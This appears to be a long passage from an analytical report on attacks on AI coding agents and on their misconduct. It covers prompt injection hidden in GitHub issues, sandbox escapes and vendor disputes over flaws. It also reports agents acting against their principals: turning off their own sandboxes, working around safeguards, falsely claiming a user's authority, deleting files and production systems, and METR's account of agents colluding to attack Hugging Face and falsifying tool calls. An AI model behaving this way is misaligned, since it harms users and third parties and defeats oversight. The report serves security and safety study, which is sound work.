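The security company Armadin found a separate attack on Cowork for Windows. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) reports that an attacker could gain full control inside the virtual machine and remove its network restrictions. Armadin confirmed this on Claude Desktop 1.9255.2.0. Anthropic does not consider it a security issue because the attacker must already be able to run code on the computer. Unlike the Mac attack, this one starts outside the virtual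 machine and gives the attacker more power inside it.

Products built for isolation have had similar problems. Two flaws in Docker Sandboxes could expose a computer's files or its connections to local services, and at least one let code inside the sandbox change files on a Mac. The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code Read and Modify macOS* (2026) reports that Docker fixed both in version 0.42.0 and that nobody had reported an attack using them.

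### Browsers built into coding tools

Many coding tools now include a browser, so the agent can preview a web application or read documentation. An ordinary browser prevents a page from running commands on the computer, reading the user's other files or faking the address bar. On 29 October 2026, the company Forever Security reported that five coding tools each failed to enforce one of these rules. KIberblick's *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (2026) gives the dates and the state of the fixes:

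| Product | What a hostile page could do | Reported | Status on 30 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Read and send out the user's files | 27 July | No fix in 0.166.0, OpenAI working on one |
| VS Code | Read and send out the user's files | 10 September | Report rejected, no fix in 1.144.0 |
| Claude Desktop | Read and send out the user's files | 23 July | Unclear |
| Cursor | Get the agent to run a program | 10 September | Fixed on 1 October, version not stated |
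| GitHub Copilot | Show a false address | Fixed before the report | Fixed in 1.1.29 |

The attacks that read files required the user to click once to open a hostile page from a downloaded project. A sandbox for shell commands does not stop these attacks, because the browser reads the files. Anthropic rejected Forever's report but accepted an equivalent one that Noma Security filed a day later.

*Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both defend their rejections by pointing to the prompt that asks whether the user trusts a project. Gal Weizman of Forever replies that the tools are unusable without that trust, so everybody grants it. Forever sells monitoring for AI agents and has a reason to stress the danger. Still, a developer who must trust a project before the agent can examine it has no good basis for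 the decision.

### Limits that an agent can switch off

In the attack on Cursor, the sandbox initially blocked the harmful command. Zorz reports that the agent then turned the sandbox off and tried again, although the hostile page contained no instruction to do so. The agent appears to have treated the block as an ordinary obstacle to its task. Whether the attack worked depended on the model, and the user had to press Enter once.

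Text from an outsider could get the agent in DeepSeek's coding harness to disable its file sandbox without the user's approval, according to The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026). The flaw is fixed in releases from 0.1.2-alpha.2 onward.

Claude Code can also ask to retry a failed command outside the sandbox. Anthropic tells users to decline this request when they are testing whether the sandbox works. In ordinary work, a user may struggle to tell whether a command failed because it was harmful or because it needed something harmless, such as a download. If the user agrees, the command runs without the sandbox's limits, and the machine's safety again depends on the approval check.

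### Evidence that sandboxes help

The clearest measurement comes from Anthropic, which found that its sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use, because commands that stay within the sandbox's limits can run without approval. Similarly, OpenAI's snapshot of Codex found that few actions needed to leave the sandbox. These results measure convenience rather than how much harm the sandbox prevented, although people may read prompts more carefully when they see fewer of them.

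Evidence about harm is less direct. Trajectory Labs' attacks on Codex succeeded far less often with Auto-review than with full access. But full access also turns off the sandbox, so the sandbox may account for part of the difference that seems to come from Auto-review's reviewer. Measuring the sandbox's own effect would require switching it on and off while keeping the reviewer unchanged.

The harms in the Nanjing tests show what such an experiment might find. Limits like those in the last column of the worked example would probably have prevented the theft of a service key and stopped outsiders from taking remote control of the machine. They would not have protected a database stored in the project folder, because the agent needs permission to change files there.

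NVIDIA recommends controls based on the experience of its AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. It considers three mandatory:

- block network access except to known-good locations
- block writing outside the project
- block the agent from changing configuration files anywhere, including inside the project

NVIDIA's last rule is stricter than ordinary file limits because even the user could not approve such a change through the agent and would have to edit the file by hand. The rule would have blocked at least two of Pillar's seven routes, in which the agent wrote hooks or editor tasks, but it might not have blocked the one that used a background service.

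NVIDIA also recommends restricting what the agent can read, running the whole editor in the sandbox, and using a virtual machine so that the agent's code has its own kernel. It suggests using a separate program to give the agent short-lived credentials for the current task only. It does not publish measurements of how much each control reduces successful attacks.

### What sandboxes cost their users

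Anthropic describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance", because the user has to configure each new capability. Ordinary coding often needs the network, for instance to download a library or call a test server. Routine commands fail if the list of approved servers is too short, but a longer list is more likely to include a server through which an attacker can take data out.

Claude Code's shell sandbox does not run directly on Windows, so Anthropic tells Windows users to use WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows, or a container or virtual machine. On Linux, the user must first install two supporting packages.

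NVIDIA recommends that the user approve every exception to the sandbox each time it is needed, because an approval given once for a good reason could later let an attack through. If exceptions are common, the user again faces the constant prompts that the sandbox was meant to reduce. To keep these requests rare, NVIDIA suggests allowing ordinary work inside the project and a short list of known needs in advance.

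A virtual machine adds some overhead, but according to NVIDIA it is often modest compared with the time model calls take. A sandbox that runs for months accumulates old code and credentials, so NVIDIA advises creating a new one for each task or rebuilding it regularly, for example once a week.

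## Records of attacks and unauthorized actions in real use

Attackers try to hijack coding agents outside the laboratory, but the first large count on GitHub found few attempts. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments and confirmed 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. Evidence of damage comes from company disclosures, security firms and users who lost files, and much of the reported damage involved no attacker.

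### Hidden instructions on GitHub

A bug report on GitHub can contain text that the web page does not display but an agent reads in the source. An attacker can use this hidden text to address a project's agent without the maintainers noticing. Nakibly and Babo, of the security company Radware, looked for hidden text that addressed AI agents.

Their main sample contains every public bug report and proposed change from June to September 2026, about 95.1 million in all. A public archive supplied roughly 47.6 million more items, including comments, from August 2025 to August 2026. Two language models sorted the hidden text, software removed passages copied from projects' own templates, and reviewers read everything that remained:

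| Stage | Items left |
|---|---|
| Searched | 142,716,078 |
| Contained hidden text | 4,902,477 |
| Flagged by a fast model | 34,448 |
| Kept by a stronger model | 13,141 |
| Left after the template check | 5,251 |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 2,281 |

The stronger model had classed 1,019 of the last 5,251 items as attacks. The reviewers agreed with only 32 of those and found the other 11 attacks among items that the model had put in a different category. A company that relied on the model's labels would have reported more than 20 times as many attacks as the reviewers found. Searching for suspicious phrases was also unreliable. In a one-month trial, 116 of 123 matches were false alarms, many of them from people discussing or testing prompt injection.

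Most of the confirmed text came from projects directing their own agents:

| Purpose of the hidden text | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Directing the project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% |
| Steering what an agent writes, such as the language of a review | 374 | 16% |
| Restricting agents or making them identify themselves | 345 | 15% |
| Attacking somebody else's agent | 43 | 2% |

Nakibly and Babo counted a text as an attack if it tried to make another party's agent act against that party. They excluded owners' tests of their own agents and harmless probes that were clearly security tests. Fewer than 43 criminals were behind the 43 attacks. One account posted 11 of them in its own repositories on one day, to make visiting agents promote the account. Six others sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an attack works, so some of the people behind them may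 have been researchers.

The attacks were also very unevenly spread. Nineteen were in repositories of six large technology organizations, including four in Gemini CLI's. Twenty-four addressed a particular agent that the project ran, usually one that sorts new bug reports. The average of one in 3.3 million therefore understates the exposure of a well-known project that lets an agent read whatever strangers submit. The most common goal, in 19 cases, was to steal the agent's secrets. Sixteen attacks tried to use the agent for the attacker's benefit, and eight tried to forge its verdict on a report or a proposed change.

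Attacks did not become more common during the four months of complete data. The monthly count fell from 15 in June, 11 of them from one account, to four in September. Projects' messages to their own agents grew fivefold, from 1.9 to 10.1 per million new items. Agents use these messages to claim jobs, hand over work and record decisions. Five projects still account for 56% of the messages.

These messages have a provenance problem like the one in the Nanjing experiments, because anyone who can comment on a project can write one in the same format. In 10 projects, the researchers found 47 messages that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge code or a skipped check. They did not examine whether the software that reads such messages verifies the author, so the weakness is plausible but unconfirmed. They saw no attack that copied a project's real format.

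### Whether the GitHub attacks would work

The count covers attempted attacks. To test whether they could succeed, Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 offline against five models with simulated tools. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest, followed the attacker's instructions in eight (19%). GPT-5.6 Terra and three Claude 5.5 models followed them in none. Luna also had the highest attack success rate in the Gray Swan results that Anthropic published in July. Small models are a natural choice for an agent that must read every new bug report, so the cheapest setup may also be the most vulnerable to malicious reports from strangers.

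Each model gave only one response to each attack, and a model with no failures in 43 tries could still have a true failure rate of up to about 8%. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer to 22 of the 43 items, which stops the attack but also leaves the legitimate job undone.

The attacks probably failed because attackers have made little effort so far. In its September system card, Anthropic reports that a stronger version of Shade, the automated attacker described earlier, succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 with thinking on and no probes, and in 18.21% with probes. Like the earlier version, it had trained on the test scenarios, but its results still suggest that the attacks people post on GitHub are a poor guide to what a well-resourced attacker could do.

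On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact, and only one of the targeted projects had removed an attack. Closing a bug report does not delete its text, so an agent that reads old reports can still encounter the hidden instructions.

The true number of attacks on GitHub is certainly higher than 43. The study left out visible instructions, source code and the instruction files that most models obeyed in the GitInject tests. Its coverage of comments was also limited, because by August 2026 the archive held only about 2% as many bug reports as the researchers' own collection. However, attacks were very rare in README files, which the Nanjing researchers used for their experiments. Only four of the two million most popular repositories had an attack in their README, and these were two different attacks, each found in two copies of a project.

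### Attacks that reached users

In July 2025, an outsider got a harmful instruction into an official release of Amazon Q Developer's extension for Visual Studio Code, directing the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. In its security bulletin, Amazon identified the affected release as version 1.84.0 and said that customers' systems were unchanged because a syntax error had stopped the code from running.

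Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* (2026) reports that on 26 August 2025 attackers published tampered versions of Nx, a widely used tool for building software. The tampered versions stole login keys and other secrets and posted them in public GitHub repositories under the victims' accounts. GitHub disabled the repositories about eight hours later. By then, the security company Wiz had identified more than a thousand valid GitHub tokens, dozens of other working credentials and roughly 20,000 other files.

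The tampered versions of Nx also looked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q on the victim's machine, and used any they found to search for sensitive files with approval checks off. The attackers' program was already running with the developer's rights and could instruct the agent directly, so this was not a prompt injection in the usual sense. It is unclear how much the agents added to the theft. Docker writes both that the malware searched the machine itself and that it left the searching to an agent where one was available, and the count of stolen tokens does not separate those found by agents from those found by the malware itself. Docker also says that in many cases an agent, not the developer, had installed Nx, but it gives no number.

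The largest campaign of 2026 in Docker's account targeted OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. Early in the year, Koi Security found 341 malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's marketplace and traced 335 of them to one campaign, known as ClawHavoc. The add-ons' instructions led the agent to ask its user to install a disguised program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency. By mid-February, further scans had raised the count to at least 824 of the marketplace's 10,700 add-ons, or about 8%, but this figure does not show how many people installed one. OpenClaw also does many jobs besides coding, so the campaign is only indirect evidence about products such as Codex.

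| Case | What the attacker achieved | Confirmed harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text on GitHub, 2025–26 | Posted 43 attacks | Not measured |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Got an instruction into an official release | None, according to Amazon |
| Nx, August 2025 | Ran code on developers' machines | More than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens exposed |
| ClawHavoc, early 2026 | Placed 335 add-ons in a marketplace | Password-stealing program confirmed, number of victims not given |

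In all three product cases, the attackers worked through software that people chose to install. None is a confirmed case of serious harm from text that an agent happened to read, which is the situation most of the experiments test.

### Agents that worked around restrictions

An agent can also exceed its authority while trying to do what its user asked. The most systematic record of this comes from Anthropic, which monitors its own internal use of Claude. Its September card covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model worked around a safeguard or other restriction to finish a job. In fewer than 0.001%, it prepared scripts to start other agents with approval checks off, although it was itself running in auto mode. Auto mode blocked the one such launch that Anthropic describes in detail.

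In another case, a sub-agent declined to post a code review because the request came from another agent and not from the user. The main agent then gave the job to a new sub-agent and falsely presented the order as the user's own words. Auto mode blocked this too. Here the model made the false claim, whereas in the Nanjing experiments the harness supplied the wrong label. A harness that correctly recorded the source of each message would help with both problems, provided that sub-agents relied on the record over the message's wording.

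The percentages are small partly because they are measured per completion, which is one response from the model. A long coding job can take hundreds of completions. If workarounds occurred in 0.01% of completions, up to 1% of jobs with 100 completions would include at least one, and a company whose agents produced a million completions a day could expect about 100 workarounds a day. The actual rates are lower by an unknown amount, because Anthropic gives only upper limits. It also does not state the number of completions alongside these figures, so readers cannot tell how many times the rarer behaviour occurred.

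The monitored traffic mixed everyday work with evaluations, some of which deliberately put a model under pressure, so the rate for ordinary coding could be higher or lower. All the traffic was internal to Anthropic, whose staff may give agents different tasks and access than customers do. The figures include attempts that auto mode blocked, so they overstate how often a workaround had any effect.

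They may also understate how often the model tried. The count comes from automated monitoring, and if that monitoring catches a share d of the real cases, then

actual rate = detected rate / d

If d were 50%, the actual rate would be double the detected rate. We can't assume that d is close to 100%, because according to the same card, Mythos 5.1 was among the best models in tests at completing a hidden side task without detection. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The monitoring found no overtly malicious actions or long-running deception, but it would be most likely to miss such behaviour in a model that was good at hiding it.

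A company outside Anthropic found one incident while testing the model, which had read files outside its sandbox in one of thousands of trials. The company then searched its older records and found that Claude Fable 5 had done the same thing earlier, unnoticed. Anthropic rates the incident low in severity because the model did not hide what it did and changed nothing outside the test.

### Unintended actions on real websites

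Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

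Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, claiming that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. A false witness statement can waste investigators' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person, but a purely technical measure of harm would miss this effect because the model did not break into anything or steal any data.

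Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier. It withholds the organizations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders can do little to check Anthropic's judgment about impact. The four categories describe kinds of behaviour, not how often they occur, so they cannot be compared with the monitoring percentages.

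### Lost files and a disputed outage

The records of lost data come mainly from users. On 21 October 2025, the developer Mike Wolak filed a public report that Claude Code had run a deletion command starting from the root of his Linux file system. According to Docker, the logs showed that the operating system had blocked thousands of attempts to delete its own files, but every file that belonged to Wolak was gone. Anthropic labelled the report as a bug and a security issue.

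Wolak had not turned off Claude Code's approval checks. Docker blames the permission system for failing to recognize how much the command would delete. The vulnerability reports describe the same kind of failure, in which a check approves something other than what finally happens, but this one occurred in ordinary use. A sandbox that blocked writes outside the project would have saved most of the files without having to analyze the command.

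Backups can limit the damage when an agent exceeds its permissions. In early 2026, Nick Davidov, the founder of a venture capital firm, asked Claude Cowork to tidy his wife's desktop and gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files. It deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos. Davidov recovered the photos because Apple's iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days.

Harm to a company can extend to its customers. In December 2025, an Amazon engineer used Kiro, the company's coding agent, to fix a small bug in a tool that shows customers their cloud spending. Docker, citing a *Financial Times* report based on four people familiar with the matter, says that Kiro deleted the tool's entire production environment to rebuild it. The tool was unavailable for 13 hours in one of Amazon's regions in mainland China. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and called AI's involvement a coincidence.

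Both explanations can be true. The role gave Kiro more authority than a small repair required, and according to the newspaper, Kiro used it drastically. An engineer with the same role could have done the same damage, but would probably have hesitated or asked a colleague first. Amazon later required a second person to review access to production systems, which is a remedy under either explanation.

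### Many agents together: the Hugging Face incident

The main record of many agents acting together comes from a test at OpenAI in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate and then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two employees of METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI systems) and one from Redwood Research (an AI safety organization) spent six days at OpenAI studying the records.

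The test, ExploitGym, asks agents to break into a program by exploiting a particular flaw. Its developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, found one another and set up a shared message board. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test scored them.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
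| Agents started in the tests | Tens of thousands |
| Agents that used the message board | About 1,200 |
| Messages and files they exchanged | More than 70,000 |
| Agents that joined the attack | About 700 |
| Share of agents in the attack running an unreleased research model | About 95% |
| Share running GPT-5.6 Sol | About 5% |
| Share of studied transcripts with falsified tool calls | About 7% |

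The 700 attackers were a small minority of all the agents but most of those that used the board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it. The falsified tool calls that METR found were small experiments, but they matter to anyone who relies on an agent's transcript to reconstruct what it did.

The agents gained the ability to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers and moved further into its systems until the company cut off their access on 13 July. They also used a cloud sandbox belonging to another company's customer and gained administrator rights over an internal OpenAI service. OpenAI has said that agents compromised more of its own infrastructure after that date. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover those later events or the full extent of the break-in.

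Ordinary development differs from this test in almost every way that would make such an attack likely. OpenAI had told the agents to hack software and had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking. Most of the agents ran a highly persistent model that OpenAI never intended to release. Thousands worked at the same time on a shared service, often on tasks they could not complete, whereas a developer usually runs far fewer agents on a task they can complete. The 700 attackers therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a developer's sub-agents would act together against someone else.

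The incident is still partly relevant to delegation because the agents assigned work to one another. One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. METR notes that agents may have taken such requests as instructions. But mislabelled messages cannot fully explain why the agents joined the attack, because their reasoning shows they knew it was outside their assigned task. They joined because they thought it would help the group. Better message provenance would not necessarily stop an agent that complies with a request it knows has no authority.

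METR also concluded that the group achieved things a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. This is the best available sign that running agents in parallel can itself add risk. However, it is METR's judgment about one incident, and nobody has run the same tasks with the agents properly separated.

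The investigators had unusual access, but OpenAI chose the period they covered, agreed the seven questions with them, and could redact information that was not public. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were far too long for a person to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. METR reports that the model sometimes adopted the attackers' point of view in its summaries, and that it cannot rule out deliberate deception by the model. The broad numbers are better supported than the account of what particular agents intended.

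### Late discoveries

Willison reports that OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic found that Claude had gained access to real organizations' systems in six of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs. The six runs belonged to three incidents, the earliest from April. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

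Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that that search missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while collecting material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic kept full transcripts of its tests but did not notice this break-in at a real organization for about seven months. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or greater severity. An ordinary company that uses coding agents is unlikely to keep such complete records or search them so thoroughly.

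These delays also affect incident databases. The OECD entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dated 1 September, contains a machine-written summary that places the incidents between April and July. Anthropic disclosed the January incident eight days after that date.

The rates from different tests also vary too widely to combine. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs (21%) of a hacking challenge set by the UK AI Security Institute. In Anthropic's first search, about 0.004% of runs involved a break-in. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, counted a wider range of actions, and tested only one model. Neither figure measures how often agents misbehave in general or when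 a developer asks one to fix a bug.

### Selective publicity and missing totals

Public accounts overrepresent dramatic, permanent losses, because a user who loses every file has more reason to warn others than one who restores a deleted folder in a minute. Companies may also keep quiet about their own losses. The Kiro outage became public only because people inside Amazon spoke to a newspaper two months later. Anthropic says it could not describe two further observations by outside testers without a third party's approval, although it considers both less concerning than the sandbox case.

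Docker sells sandboxes for coding agents, so it has a commercial interest in publicizing incidents, and its article presents each one as a reason to use a sandbox. The article also cites a study of nearly 700 cases of AI misbehaviour, which found a roughly fivefold rise between October 2025 and March 2026. More people were using agents and watching for failures by the end of that period, so a rise in reports does not by itself show that agents had become more dangerous.

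The larger obstacle is that the lists of incidents come without totals of use. Docker counts at least ten publicly documented incidents across six products in the 16 months to February 2026. To turn that into a risk for each job, one would need to know how many jobs the agents did and what share of incidents became public:

risk per job = known incidents / (share made public × total jobs)

If agents did 100 million jobs in that time and one incident in ten became public, the risk would be one in a million per job. If they did a billion jobs and only one incident in a thousand became public, it would be one in 100,000. Both sets of numbers are invented, and the published incidents are compatible with either.

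Vendors could narrow this range by counting sessions and commands, which they can do even where they do not read what customers write. They could also have people read a random sample of their own staff's sessions, including ones the monitor had passed as harmless, to estimate d, the share of real cases that the monitoring catches.

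## How vendors and reviewers describe the risk

In early 2026, Wiz sent much the same report to six companies, which disagreed about whether it described a security flaw. Without reliable data on how often harm occurs, developers depend heavily on how vendors and reviewers describe the risk. Those descriptions reflect different views of what a vendor should be responsible for.

### Six answers to GhostApproval

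The GhostApproval report concerned hostile projects that disguise a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer as one of their own. Wiz gives these dates for the vendors' responses up to publication on 8 July:

| Vendor | Report sent | Response | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 March | Fixed on 27 May | CVE-2026-12958 |
| Google | 26 February | Fixed on 22 May | Under consideration |
| Cursor | 27 February | Fix announced on 5 June | CVE-2026-50549 |
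| Anthropic | 14 February | Rejected on 15 February, newer versions warn the user | None listed |
| Augment | 12 and 14 February | Acknowledged on 24 February, no further update | None listed |
| Cognition (Windsurf) | 2 March | Acknowledged on 23 June, no further update | None listed |

The three vendors that treated the report as a vulnerability took 83 to 98 days to fix it. Wiz's summary lists Augment and Windsurf as "in progress", but neither company had announced a fix. Cognition took 113 days to confirm that it had received the report.

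Anthropic decided fastest and was the only vendor to argue that the behaviour was acceptable. It replied that the case was outside its threat model, the set of attacks it commits to stopping. A user must confirm that they trust a folder before Claude Code starts work there, and in Wiz's test the user had also approved the edit. Wiz answered that people can't give informed consent when the prompt names the wrong file.

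Claude Code now shows the kind of warning that Wiz recommends. Anthropic first declined to comment on whether the report had prompted this, then explained that its first reply was automatic and that it had added the warning nine days before Wiz wrote. Because the warning came first, it is not an admission that Wiz was right, but it does suggest that Anthropic's own engineers thought users needed the missing information.

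AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, covers a second flaw, which could allow commands in a hostile project's configuration files to run. According to the bulletin, the user must first trust the project. Amazon assigned the flaw a CVE and fixed it, although Anthropic treats that condition as a reason to reject a report.

### The Cowork dispute on Windows

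Anthropic rejected Armadin's report of an attack on Claude Cowork for Windows for a different reason. According to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026), Anthropic replied four days after the 20 March report that the attack did not qualify because the attacker must already be able to run code on the computer.

This argument is reasonable and common in computer security. Someone who can run programs as the user can usually read the user's files already, so controlling a virtual machine on the same computer adds little. The phrase "full sandbox escape" may also mislead, because Armadin did not break out of the virtual machine into Windows, but only escaped a sandbox inside it.

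Virtual machines on personal computers used to be mainly a developer's tool, and Armadin answers that installing them for non-technical staff creates places that a company's security software struggles to monitor. Anthropic concedes much of this in *How we contain Claude across products*, which explains that Cowork appears to such software as one opaque process, and that the logs Anthropic offers administrators afterwards are no substitute for live monitoring. An intruder could therefore gain a hiding place without gaining access to any more files, which matters more to a company's security team than to a person using Cowork at home.

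Armadin advises companies that don't need Cowork to uninstall Claude Desktop, and the rest to restrict which applications can run.

### What a user agrees to by trusting a folder

Anthropic accepts reports about what happens before the user has agreed to anything. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, it received three in which Claude Code ran or processed a project's material before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer. Check Point Research, part of a company that sells security products, also found a way to bypass the user's consent to external tool servers. Anthropic had responded to an earlier report from the same team with a security advisory and a better dialog.

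Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, from May 2026, describes how Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI start a project's tool servers as soon as the developer accepts the project folder. The report examined Claude Code 2.1.129. Anthropic declined it, saying that accepting the folder means consenting to the project's full configuration. Adversa says an earlier dialog warned about tool servers and let the user opt out, but that Anthropic removed this warning in version 2.1. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* adds that the prompt to accept the folder defaults to "yes" in most cases.

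No vendor could accept responsibility for everything a trusted project does. Developers run strangers' code on purpose, and `npm test` in a malicious project runs malicious code whether an agent or a person types it. A workable rule might be that users consent only to what the prompt accurately describes. Under that rule, the user bears the risk of a malicious test script, but the vendor is at fault for GhostApproval because the prompt named a different file. TrustFall is harder to classify because the dialog refers to the project in general but does not list the programs that will start.

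The argument that the user consented has also become weaker as users are asked to approve less. Anthropic rejected GhostApproval on the grounds that the user had made two decisions, one about the folder and one about the edit. In auto mode, now the default, a classifier usually makes the second decision, and in unattended runs the user may make neither. Adversa's demonstration against automated GitHub jobs needed no keypress. Nobody had judged the particular project that the automation opened, although someone had set up the automation itself.

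### What a user can be expected to understand

In its containment article, Anthropic describes the typical Claude Code user as a developer who can read shell commands and will probably understand the risk of approving one. Cowork is for general office work. Anthropic writes that Cowork users should not have to judge such commands, so it recommends limits that are always on for them.

The article also contains evidence that technical skill is not enough to protect users. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an Anthropic employee to start Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine instructions but included a request to send out login credentials. Claude carried out the theft in 24 of 25 trials. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the theft, because the user had typed the instruction and nothing about it would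 have triggered the classifier.

In the same month, Anthropic told Wiz that GhostApproval was outside its threat model because the user had given approval. Anthropic's engineers expect users to be deceived, yet this reply left users to bear the consequences of a deceptive prompt. The two positions are compatible, since a company can protect people from mistakes without treating each mistake as a product flaw.

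### What advisories tell users

An advisory should let users find out whether they are affected and what could happen to them. Amazon's bulletin clearly identifies who is affected, listing the affected versions of the language server and four plugins. It also lists the fixed versions and states that no workaround exists. It is less clear about the consequences. It describes the cause of the GhostApproval flaw but not the outcome, so readers have to consult OSV's *CVE-2026-12958* (2026) to learn that the flaw may allow changes to files outside the project.

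Severity scores can also make similar flaws look quite different. OSV lists Amazon's flaw at 8.5 out of 10, as a local attack that requires some user involvement. NVD's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail* lists Cursor's at 9.3, as a network attack that requires no user involvement. Wiz describes a user who clicks "Accept" in Cursor, whereas the CVE entry describes an agent that creates the disguised file itself and writes to it without approval. The entry may cover another route to the same underlying fault.

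The 9.3 score comes from GitHub, since NVD had not yet made its own assessment. MITRE's *CVE-2026-50549* also includes a rating from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which lists the technical impact as total but records no known exploitation. A company that ranked its repairs by score alone would miss the difference between possible damage and known attacks.

When a vendor decides that a report is not a vulnerability, users may get no advisory. A dated notice from Anthropic could have shown which versions of Claude Code displayed the GhostApproval warning. The company has also quietly fixed flaws that it did accept as vulnerabilities. *Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026) reports Guan's complaint that this had happened twice in five months with Claude Code's sandbox.

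### Documentation, system cards and launch claims

Longer documents differ in what they reveal about versions, remaining risk and delegation:

| Document | Versions given | Remaining risk | Sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's containment article | Models only | Past failures and auto mode's miss rate | A growing concern |
| Anthropic's auto mode announcement, August 2026 | Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5 in the outside test | Miss rates, and advice to review high-stakes changes | No separate results |
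| Claude Opus 5 system card, July 2026 | Models | Attack success rates | No prompt injection test with delegation |
| Amazon's bulletin | Language server and plugins | No workaround before updating | Not discussed |

Willison (2026), in *How we contain Claude across products*, complains that makers of sandboxes rarely document them thoroughly, and praises Anthropic's account as an exception. The account describes a case in which Cowork's network limits worked as designed, but an attacker still obtained a user's files through Anthropic's own service, which Cowork has to contact to work. Anthropic had treated its list of approved addresses as a list of safe destinations, and now advises developers to consider everything each address allows an agent to do.

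The article also warns that an attacker gains a new route if a main agent trusts a sub-agent's report more than ordinary tool output, which Anthropic lists among emerging risks. Anthropic's product documentation explains sub-agents' permissions in much more detail, but those details do not help a developer estimate how often a sub-agent will follow an attacker's instructions. The Nanjing tests measured the risk in the opposite direction, from the main agent to the sub-agent, and none of the documents in the table gives a comparable figure.

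Some of Anthropic's claims for auto mode were stronger than its evidence. Anthropic wrote that its research suggests auto mode "leads to fewer harmful actions" than manual approval, but its comparison of flagged sessions can't establish that because users had chosen their own mode. The announcement also lists the theft of code and secrets among the actions the classifier is "designed to never approve". The classifier can apply that rule only to thefts it detects, and it detected most but not all of them in Anthropic's own tests.

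Anthropic discloses some of the limits in its announcement. It names the versions tested, says that it commissioned the outside evaluation, and states that auto mode does not eliminate risk. In October, Anthropic added that it would make auto mode the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans, and that the data in the announcement applied only to Claude Code. People without technical training may gain more from automatic review than developers do, because they are less able to judge a prompt themselves, but the published tests do not show whether this is true.

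The clearest mismatch came when Johann Rehberger reported his attack on auto mode. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Anthropic told him that the product was working as designed. In Rehberger's paraphrase, the company called auto mode a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, "not a security guarantee". Yet Anthropic writes in its security documentation that the classifier reviews actions "instead of you", and in the announcement it gives resistance to attacks as a reason to use auto mode.

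Anthropic's statements do not strictly contradict each other, because a feature can make most users safer without guaranteeing anything. But a developer who read only the announcement would probably expect the company to treat a repeatable way to bypass the classifier as a flaw.

### Reviewers' incentives

Many of the people who find flaws in coding agents also sell protection against them. Wiz's report on GhostApproval explains how the company's product detects the attack and ends by offering a demonstration. Armadin raised $189.9 million in March 2026 to develop a platform that simulates attacks. Adversa AI, which advertises product demonstrations, wrote that a related flaw in another coding tool, Grok Build, "turns that approval into theater".

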